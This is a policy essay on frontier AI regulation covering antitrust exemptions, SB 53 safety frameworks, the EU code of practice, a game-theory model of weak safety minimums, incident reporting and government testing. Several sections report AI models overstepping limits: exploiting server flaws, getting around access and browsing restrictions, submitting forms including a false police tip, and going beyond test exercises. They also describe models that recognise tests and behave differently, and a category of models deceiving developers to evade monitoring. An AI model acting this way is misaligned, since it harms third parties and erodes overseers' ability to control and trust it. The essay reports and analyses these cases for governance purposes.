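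David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The administration was equally blunt, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Wanting both isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a voluntary agreement could fill the gap until a law passes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still want the companies to hold safety talks and propose a way to structure them.

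AI developers that coordinate with each other face a real legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Just Security argues that fear of such claims already prevents useful work. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese companies.

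The main proposal for an antitrust exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. A companion bill was introduced in the House the same day. PolicySoup's legislative tracker entry, *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), lists the Senate bill as referred to the Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption at an earlier stage of the annual defence bill.

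The bill would protect companies that share information and assistance about listed security risks, which include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notify the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose.

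Just Security, whose authors' institute advised the sponsors on the bill, considers abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards. The burden of proof is a serious protection, but the provisions on delays are looser than they need to be:

- Companies must notify the department but don't need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last.
- The department must keep the notices from the public, so customers and excluded rivals may not know that there is anything to challenge.
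- The explicit bar on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to information-sharing. A delay agreement would have to fail the purpose test instead.
- If the companies prove their purpose, the Attorney General can stop a delay only by showing that it is likely to increase security risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough.

Congress could keep the exemption and still fix most of this by extending the prohibition to cover delays, setting an expiry date, and publishing each notice once secrecy no longer serves security.

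In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) doubts that a bare agreement to restrain innovation would work. He argues that companies left to choose a joint pace will choose the most profitable one, which will almost certainly be much slower than the best one for society. He proposes instead a properly run standard-setting organisation, of which the United States has about 600. Courts now judge a genuine standard under the "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to show market power and actual harm to competition. Members may agree not to deploy a product the organisation has identified as unsafe. In one leading case, a court upheld construction standards for commercial refrigerators because the challenger had shown neither discrimination nor manifestly unreasonable conduct.

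If companies agree not to release a model until it passes a particular test, a fast, careful developer can still release first, whereas an agreement that nobody will release anything before March protects the slowest developer.

Standard-setting also needs supervision. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote within the National Fire Protection Association to reject plastic conduit regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors made false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. Both groups used safety standards to keep out a competing product, without needing a legislature or a regulator.

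The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a group of unnamed antitrust experts, and virtually none wanted Congress to write a new exemption. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against lost competition at all, citing a Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence.

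Just Security replies that agency guidance can't stop private lawsuits and that formal reviews often take months. That is a good argument for protecting urgent exchanges of technical information, but a weaker one for protecting long delays, where companies have more time to seek approval and customers have more to lose. States might offer another route, as *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes. Under federal case law, a state can shield private coordination from antitrust claims if it clearly authorises the conduct and actively supervises it. The Senate bill mostly lacks such supervision.

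### What evidence of entrenchment would look like

Researchers would need to compare what happened under a safety rule with what would have happened without it to show that the rule protected incumbents. They could look for developers that keep their revenue just under $500 million, or for challengers that leave the market soon after exceeding that threshold. They could also check whether prices rose or investment in new companies fell more where the rule applied than elsewhere. A high market share for the largest developers would be weak evidence, because the cost of computing already keeps most companies from training frontier models.

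The conduit case is a good model. Sales of plastic conduit grew rapidly after the association reversed its position on it under the threat of antitrust action. Plastic conduit had been available all along, so this growth is strong evidence that the standard had been limiting sales.

Comparable evidence for AI would still be hard to gather because the binding laws are so new. R Street argues from motive and opportunity, and its figures on falling prices and changing market leadership describe a market that was still competitive. Later studies could use those figures as a baseline, but few companies are likely to be near the revenue threshold, so statistical comparisons may stay weak for years. Regulators could learn more directly by asking each covered developer what it spent on compliance and how much of that it would have spent anyway.

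## Who writes the standards

A law can require a company to manage catastrophic risk, but nobody can check whether the company has complied until someone decides which risks count, how to test for them, what result is too dangerous and what the company must do when it gets that result. Whoever makes these decisions controls much of what the law requires.

If a developer has a duty to test whether its model helps people build biological weapons, the result depends on what the tester compares the model with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If a developer instead compared its new model with the best rival model on sale, almost any model would seem to add little. A series of small steps could then lead to a very dangerous model without any one of them breaching the duty. California's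 SB 53 partly rules out this comparison. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), disregards the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't itself a general-purpose AI model.

Legislators can leave the details of a standard to the developer, to a committee of experts or companies, or to a public authority. The developer usually knows its models best but gains most from a lenient standard. A committee can pool knowledge from many places, but it often relies on companies for its members. A public authority has the strongest claim to act for the public but may have the fewest engineers. Most regimes mix these approaches. In SB 53, the legislature defined catastrophic risk itself and left developers to decide how to prevent it.

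### Standards that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risks of models that only its own staff use.

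*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law leaves the choice of standards and methods to the company. The statute doesn't specify how high a threshold may be, which tests a company must run or which safeguards must follow. If a company wrote that it seldom uses outside evaluators, it would still have described its approach to using them.

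A company can also change its framework at any time without the state's permission, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. A developer that expects to break a promise can therefore withdraw it first. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This imposes some discipline, because journalists, customers and legislators can compare the versions. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

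### Precise promises and vague ones

Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks until an outside team has spent 100 hours trying and failing to bypass its safeguards. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with advanced hacking abilities. An outsider could check the first promise against test results, but could rarely show a breach of the second. Both developers have described an approach, but only the first has given the Attorney General something to enforce. The law therefore gives the first developer a reason to write vaguer promises if it expects to pay a penalty for breaking them.

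An early dispute under SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that this category required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

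OpenAI denied any breach. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

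The framework was specific enough for outsiders to allege a breach within about a week of the release, which would have been hard if it had promised only "appropriate safeguards". But its ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence that rested largely on the company's own assessment of the model. After such a dispute, a company could make the next version of its framework clearer or looser, and SB 53 would allow either.

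In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic similarly wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

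OpenAI's legal framework is most precise about procedure. The company will reassess the document at least every 12 months and publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days, much as the statute already requires. The framework describes three tiers of hacking capability in some detail but doesn't assign particular safeguards to each. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The firmest promise on substance is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed the level OpenAI considers acceptable.

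There are good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. California and the EU define severe risks differently, and a company might stop trying out stricter practices if each one became a legal duty. But the separation means that the promises the state can most easily enforce need not be the company's most ambitious. A prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

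Statements outside any framework can also have legal consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that experimental tests were run under strict control and constant oversight. These laws are general, so after the harm has happened, a judge decides much of what they required.

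### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their promises

OpenAI loosened part of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as an improvement, with a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

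Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can define its safeguards more carefully and also add an exception. But the exception for rivals' releases seriously weakens a standard, because if every developer adopted it, the least cautious one would set the limit for all of them.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped a commitment to pause. The original policy, from September 2023, required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also contained the commitment to pause, which Firstpost describes as a duty to stop or delay training more capable models if their abilities exceeded what the company's safety controls could handle.

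Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly on safety and turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

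Anthropic also said it could have defined the safeguards for its most capable models so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Companies that write their own standards rarely describe this temptation so openly. Anthropic instead published ambitious goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". This is more honest than quietly weakening the safeguards, but it leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

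Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Like the sincere developer in the earlier example, Anthropic has made some further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

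Critics doubt that this justifies withdrawing a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. The new policy isn't weaker in every respect, since it requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outsiders review the report in some circumstances. But it drops the promise that could have cost the company most, which was to stop while its rivals continued.

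### The case for flexible standards

Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds is also the best argument for letting developers write the details. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A legislature that had written the best tests of 2023 into law might now be enforcing tests that can't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

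Companies can also correct a mistake much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can weaken its policy just as quickly, so flexibility is most valuable when somebody outside the company can object to a change.

Self-written standards can spread good practice too. Anthropic says its policy prompted it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU then began to require such documents, as Anthropic had hoped from the start. This fits the view of experts who told Wei and colleagues that companies' safety policies set the agenda for legislators.

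The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi and others) adds that when companies design their own safeguards and public bodies verify them, the disclosures produce evidence for later laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, first set out this "trust but verify" approach. The Carnegie report discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works for the Californian office that receives incident reports. People with this expertise are scarce and move between employers, and their later jobs don't make the argument wrong.

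ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives California no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The law also doesn't expressly let the state prescribe what a framework contains. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from January 2027, but only to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. To compel more detail, the state would probably have to pass a new statute or successfully argue that a very vague framework doesn't meet the existing one.

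The argument for flexibility is stronger for letting developers choose their methods than for letting them choose how much risk the public should bear. A developer's engineers probably know the best way to test for hacking ability, but they have no special authority to decide what chance of a billion-dollar attack is acceptable. A law could set the level of protection and let each developer argue that its own methods achieve it. Anthropic recommends something similar in its current policy. It asks developers to make a strong case that their models are safe, and says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each case is adequate. It also acknowledges that this is difficult because people disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like.

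### Standards written by committee

European product law commonly sets requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical experts. For the AI Act, the European Commission gave much of this work to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts. A text becomes a harmonised standard if the EU accepts it and publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

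A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Following the standard is usually cheaper and safer, so most companies end up doing what it says even though it is voluntary. If JTC 21 wrote a lenient test for a system's accuracy, a company could pass it and gain the presumption even if legislators had hoped for more.

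The committee's membership therefore matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the members came from companies or consultancies. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show whose views prevailed, and national bodies rather than individual experts vote on finished drafts at CEN and CENELEC. Companies also employ many of the people who know whether a proposed test would work.

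Committees are slow because their members have to reach broad agreement. JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025, which gave companies an argument for delaying the legal duties as well.

These standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for a code of practice that developers can rely on until harmonised standards exist. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments from roughly a thousand participants, and held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. The final version appeared in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

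The drafters shortened the list of systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Four compulsory categories remained: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The change reduced the developers' work, and their separate workshops gave them an opportunity to ask for it. But there was a respectable case for concentrating on catastrophes and leaving discrimination to other laws, so we can't tell from the sequence of drafts alone why the drafters made the change.

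The Code also shows how an outside standard can bring a risk back into a company's framework after the company has dropped it. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. A year later, its Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework's treatment of this risk is still thin. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Even when a committee lists a risk, the developer still decides much of how to address it.

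The Code fills in other details that SB 53 leaves open. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI's document says the company will also update its report if it has reason to think its earlier grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. It will consider whether its most capable models need an update every six months. California could have written similar requirements without telling developers which tests to use.

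### When a public authority sets a minimum

A legislature or regulator can also set the requirement itself. Singer and Phillips-Robins recall that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models. A public standard like this keeps companies from setting their own limits, but the legislature or regulator still has to decide which companies it should bind.

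Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a mathematical model that a badly placed minimum can make products less safe. The model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
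2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model and pays for that work.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add and pays for the addition.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue. If either company had walked away, both would have earned nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, the two companies split revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of its own contribution. If the developer contributes *g* and the specialist contributes *s*, the developer's profit is (*g* + *s*)/2 − *g*² and the specialist's is (*g* + *s*)/2 − *s*². Each company gets half a unit of revenue for an extra unit of safety. Without regulation, each stops at a contribution of 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than the revenue it would gain. The product's safety is then 0.5,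 and each company earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

The finished product already reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that it reaches 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.2401, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so it is better off than before, while safety falls to 0.49.

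The table applies the same arithmetic to stronger rules.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

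If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that binds only the specialist reduces safety. The drop is largest just above 0.375, at about a quarter. Below 0.375 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5 the rule makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in this way however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

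A strict rule that applies only to the specialist raises safety to 1, but the developer takes all the profit and does just enough work to keep the specialist from leaving. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to ask legislators to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, whether or not it believes this is the better policy.

Binding both companies doubles safety from 0.5 to 1 and raises both profits. They couldn't reach this result through a promise alone, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5 and raise its profit from 0.25 to about 0.31. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without an agreement, so it wouldn't contribute 0.5. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies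 openly call for regulation.

They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mostly at the specialist again backfired when set just below the unregulated level of safety. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on each.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that customers pay more for a safer product and that outsiders are not harmed. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company in the simple version of the model would provide any without a rule, so a minimum could not make matters worse. Catastrophic risks are closer to that case, since most of the victims would not be customers. The result is therefore more relevant to qualities that buyers notice, such as the accuracy of a medical chatbot.

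The model also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. This is plausible for a chatbot's accuracy but much less so for an AI model's knowledge of weapons. Another assumption is that costs rise steeply as a company does more, although Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to work for a wider range of cost curves. Finally, the model assumes that everyone can measure safety as a single number, and that a company that can't meet the minimum leaves the market rather than cheating. Regulators of frontier AI have no such number, and companies may break the rules if they expect to get away with it.

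## Monitoring that depends on what developers report

A company's chances of getting away with breaking a rule depend largely on who would find out. A food inspector can buy a product from a shop and test it without the manufacturer's help. A regulator can similarly test a released AI model by prompting it, but the developer holds the model itself, the logs of what it has done and the results of internal tests.

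Much of the risk also arises before release, because developers often use their most capable models internally first. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that this internal use is among the least governed parts of frontier AI, since most rules apply only once a company releases a product. The EU AI Act imposes some duties during development but largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to sell. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though not the evidence behind those assessments. Developers must send the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

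### Where a regulator can get information

Public disclosure lets anyone read the safety frameworks and test results that developers publish, but developers largely decide what goes into them. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a developer could honestly publish every test result and still give a false picture, because recent AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. By contrast, if a company keeps the formula of a criminal-sentencing program secret, a court could force it to reveal the formula, and any competent statistician could then check it. Rost also rates six oversight arrangements and finds more strain where the AI is more capable. Those ratings are one person's judgment, and Rost concedes that weaker institutions could explain the pattern equally well.

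Developers file incident reports to notify an authority of serious safety events. The reports are evidence of what a model did rather than how it performed in a test, but they cover only events that the developer noticed and that fit the legal definition.

Government testers with direct access to a model can choose their own questions. But they see only the version they receive, and they may miss how the developer uses the model day to day.

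Employees can reveal things that outsiders did not think to ask about, such as a warning that managers ignored. Legal protection makes this less risky for them. Their disclosures are still an unreliable source, because someone must risk a career to make them, and one employee may know only part of what happened.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

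- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

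The table compares California's duty with those in New York and the EU. Governor Hochul's office described New York's deadline in these terms when she signed the RAISE Act.

| Regime | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
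| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |

The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

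California's definition is much narrower, mainly because two of its four categories require death or injury. If thieves stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first category until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital's computers, but staff restored them before any patient was hurt, the third category would not apply either. Even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The deception category does cover near misses, but the developer is the first to judge whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased. A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out many events that could warn a regulator before anyone dies.

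### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reported that the forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

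On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent another form, this time to the Philadelphia police, saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the website contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

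The tip went to spam, so it never diverted an investigation. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and a false tip is far from a catastrophe. The reporting duty also covers only models above the law's computing threshold, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. The public learned of the incident because Anthropic searched its own logs and published what it found. Another developer could legally have done neither.

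### How a discovery clock rewards slow detection

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then, 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police had passed. If the law had required Anthropic to report the incident, and telling the police had counted as a report, Anthropic would have met California's deadline of 13 October with six days to spare but missed New York's deadline of 1 October by six days. Both deadlines would have run from the date of discovery, so they would not have covered the 72 days before it.

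A made-up example shows the incentive this creates. Two developers each have ten reportable incidents a year, and each report costs the developer 3 in official inquiries and bad press. The careful developer spends 20 reviewing its logs and finds all ten within a day. The careless one spends 5 and finds two after three months.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing logs | 20 | 5 |
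| Incidents found | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of reports | 30 | 6 |
| Total cost | 50 | 11 |

If both developers promptly report the incidents they discover, both comply with the law, and the careless one saves 39. Developers still have their own reasons to monitor, since a missed problem may get worse. In this example, careful monitoring pays for itself if each of the eight missed incidents would cost the developer more than about 5. But that calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, who may never find out which company caused it.

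If the clock started when the incident happened instead, a developer that discovered the incident after the deadline would already have broken the law, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. With a 15-day limit, Anthropic's deadline would have passed on 2 August, eight weeks before the company knew about the tip.

Legislators could instead keep counting the reporting deadline from discovery and require developers to search their logs at set intervals. Each report could state both when the incident happened and when the developer found it, so that regulators could see which companies are slow to find incidents. The law could also start the countdown once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so that it couldn't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

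Slow detection can also be unintentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts.

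Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company that was actively looking. The outside review helped to uncover it before METR had received the records, because Anthropic had to work out which records it held.

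### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also learn a lot from talking to staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely staff can talk. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

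The researchers deny this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' open letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

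Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI could have authorised an employee to speak to METR but not to share a particular document, and a company has good reason to protect details that would help someone steal its models. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was fair. Either way, employees who don't know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less, as the researchers' letter warned.

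Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access.

### Whether whistleblower law would help

SB 53's whistleblower protection probably doesn't cover communication with METR. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Some safety researchers would meet this condition, but the law also limits whom they may tell and what about:

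- The employee must tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator is not on the list, even one that the company itself hired.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Routine discussion of how an incident happened may show neither.

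The open letter doesn't help the researchers' legal position much, because they sent it after OpenAI had dismissed them. They would have a stronger claim if they had earlier raised a qualifying concern with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This assumes that California law governed their employment.

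The state could close part of the gap by adding evaluators to the list when a developer has engaged them to investigate an incident. Companies would reasonably object if this let staff hand over anything they liked, so the protection could be limited to information relevant to the investigation and to evaluators with a legal duty to keep it confidential.

### What government testers can see and do

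The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither has a statutory right to demand a model or block its release.

Voluntary access can still reveal a lot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published these findings itself on 4 August.

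Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because they can't switch off a model's safeguards. If the model misbehaves in 9 of every 43 attempts, a tester has a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in one attempt and a 31 per cent chance in five. A company can therefore limit what a tester discovers by allowing little time. Testing can also be dangerous, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

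Mehta proposes measuring the quality of access by weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and by how much of the model the tester can see. An hour with access to the model's full internals would count as 1, and an hour using only the public interface as 0.2. For equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through the public interface would count the same as 200 hours with full access. Mehta offers these weights as placeholders, and nobody has shown that they are accurate. The measure would at least stop a developer from presenting many hours of shallow testing as thorough scrutiny.

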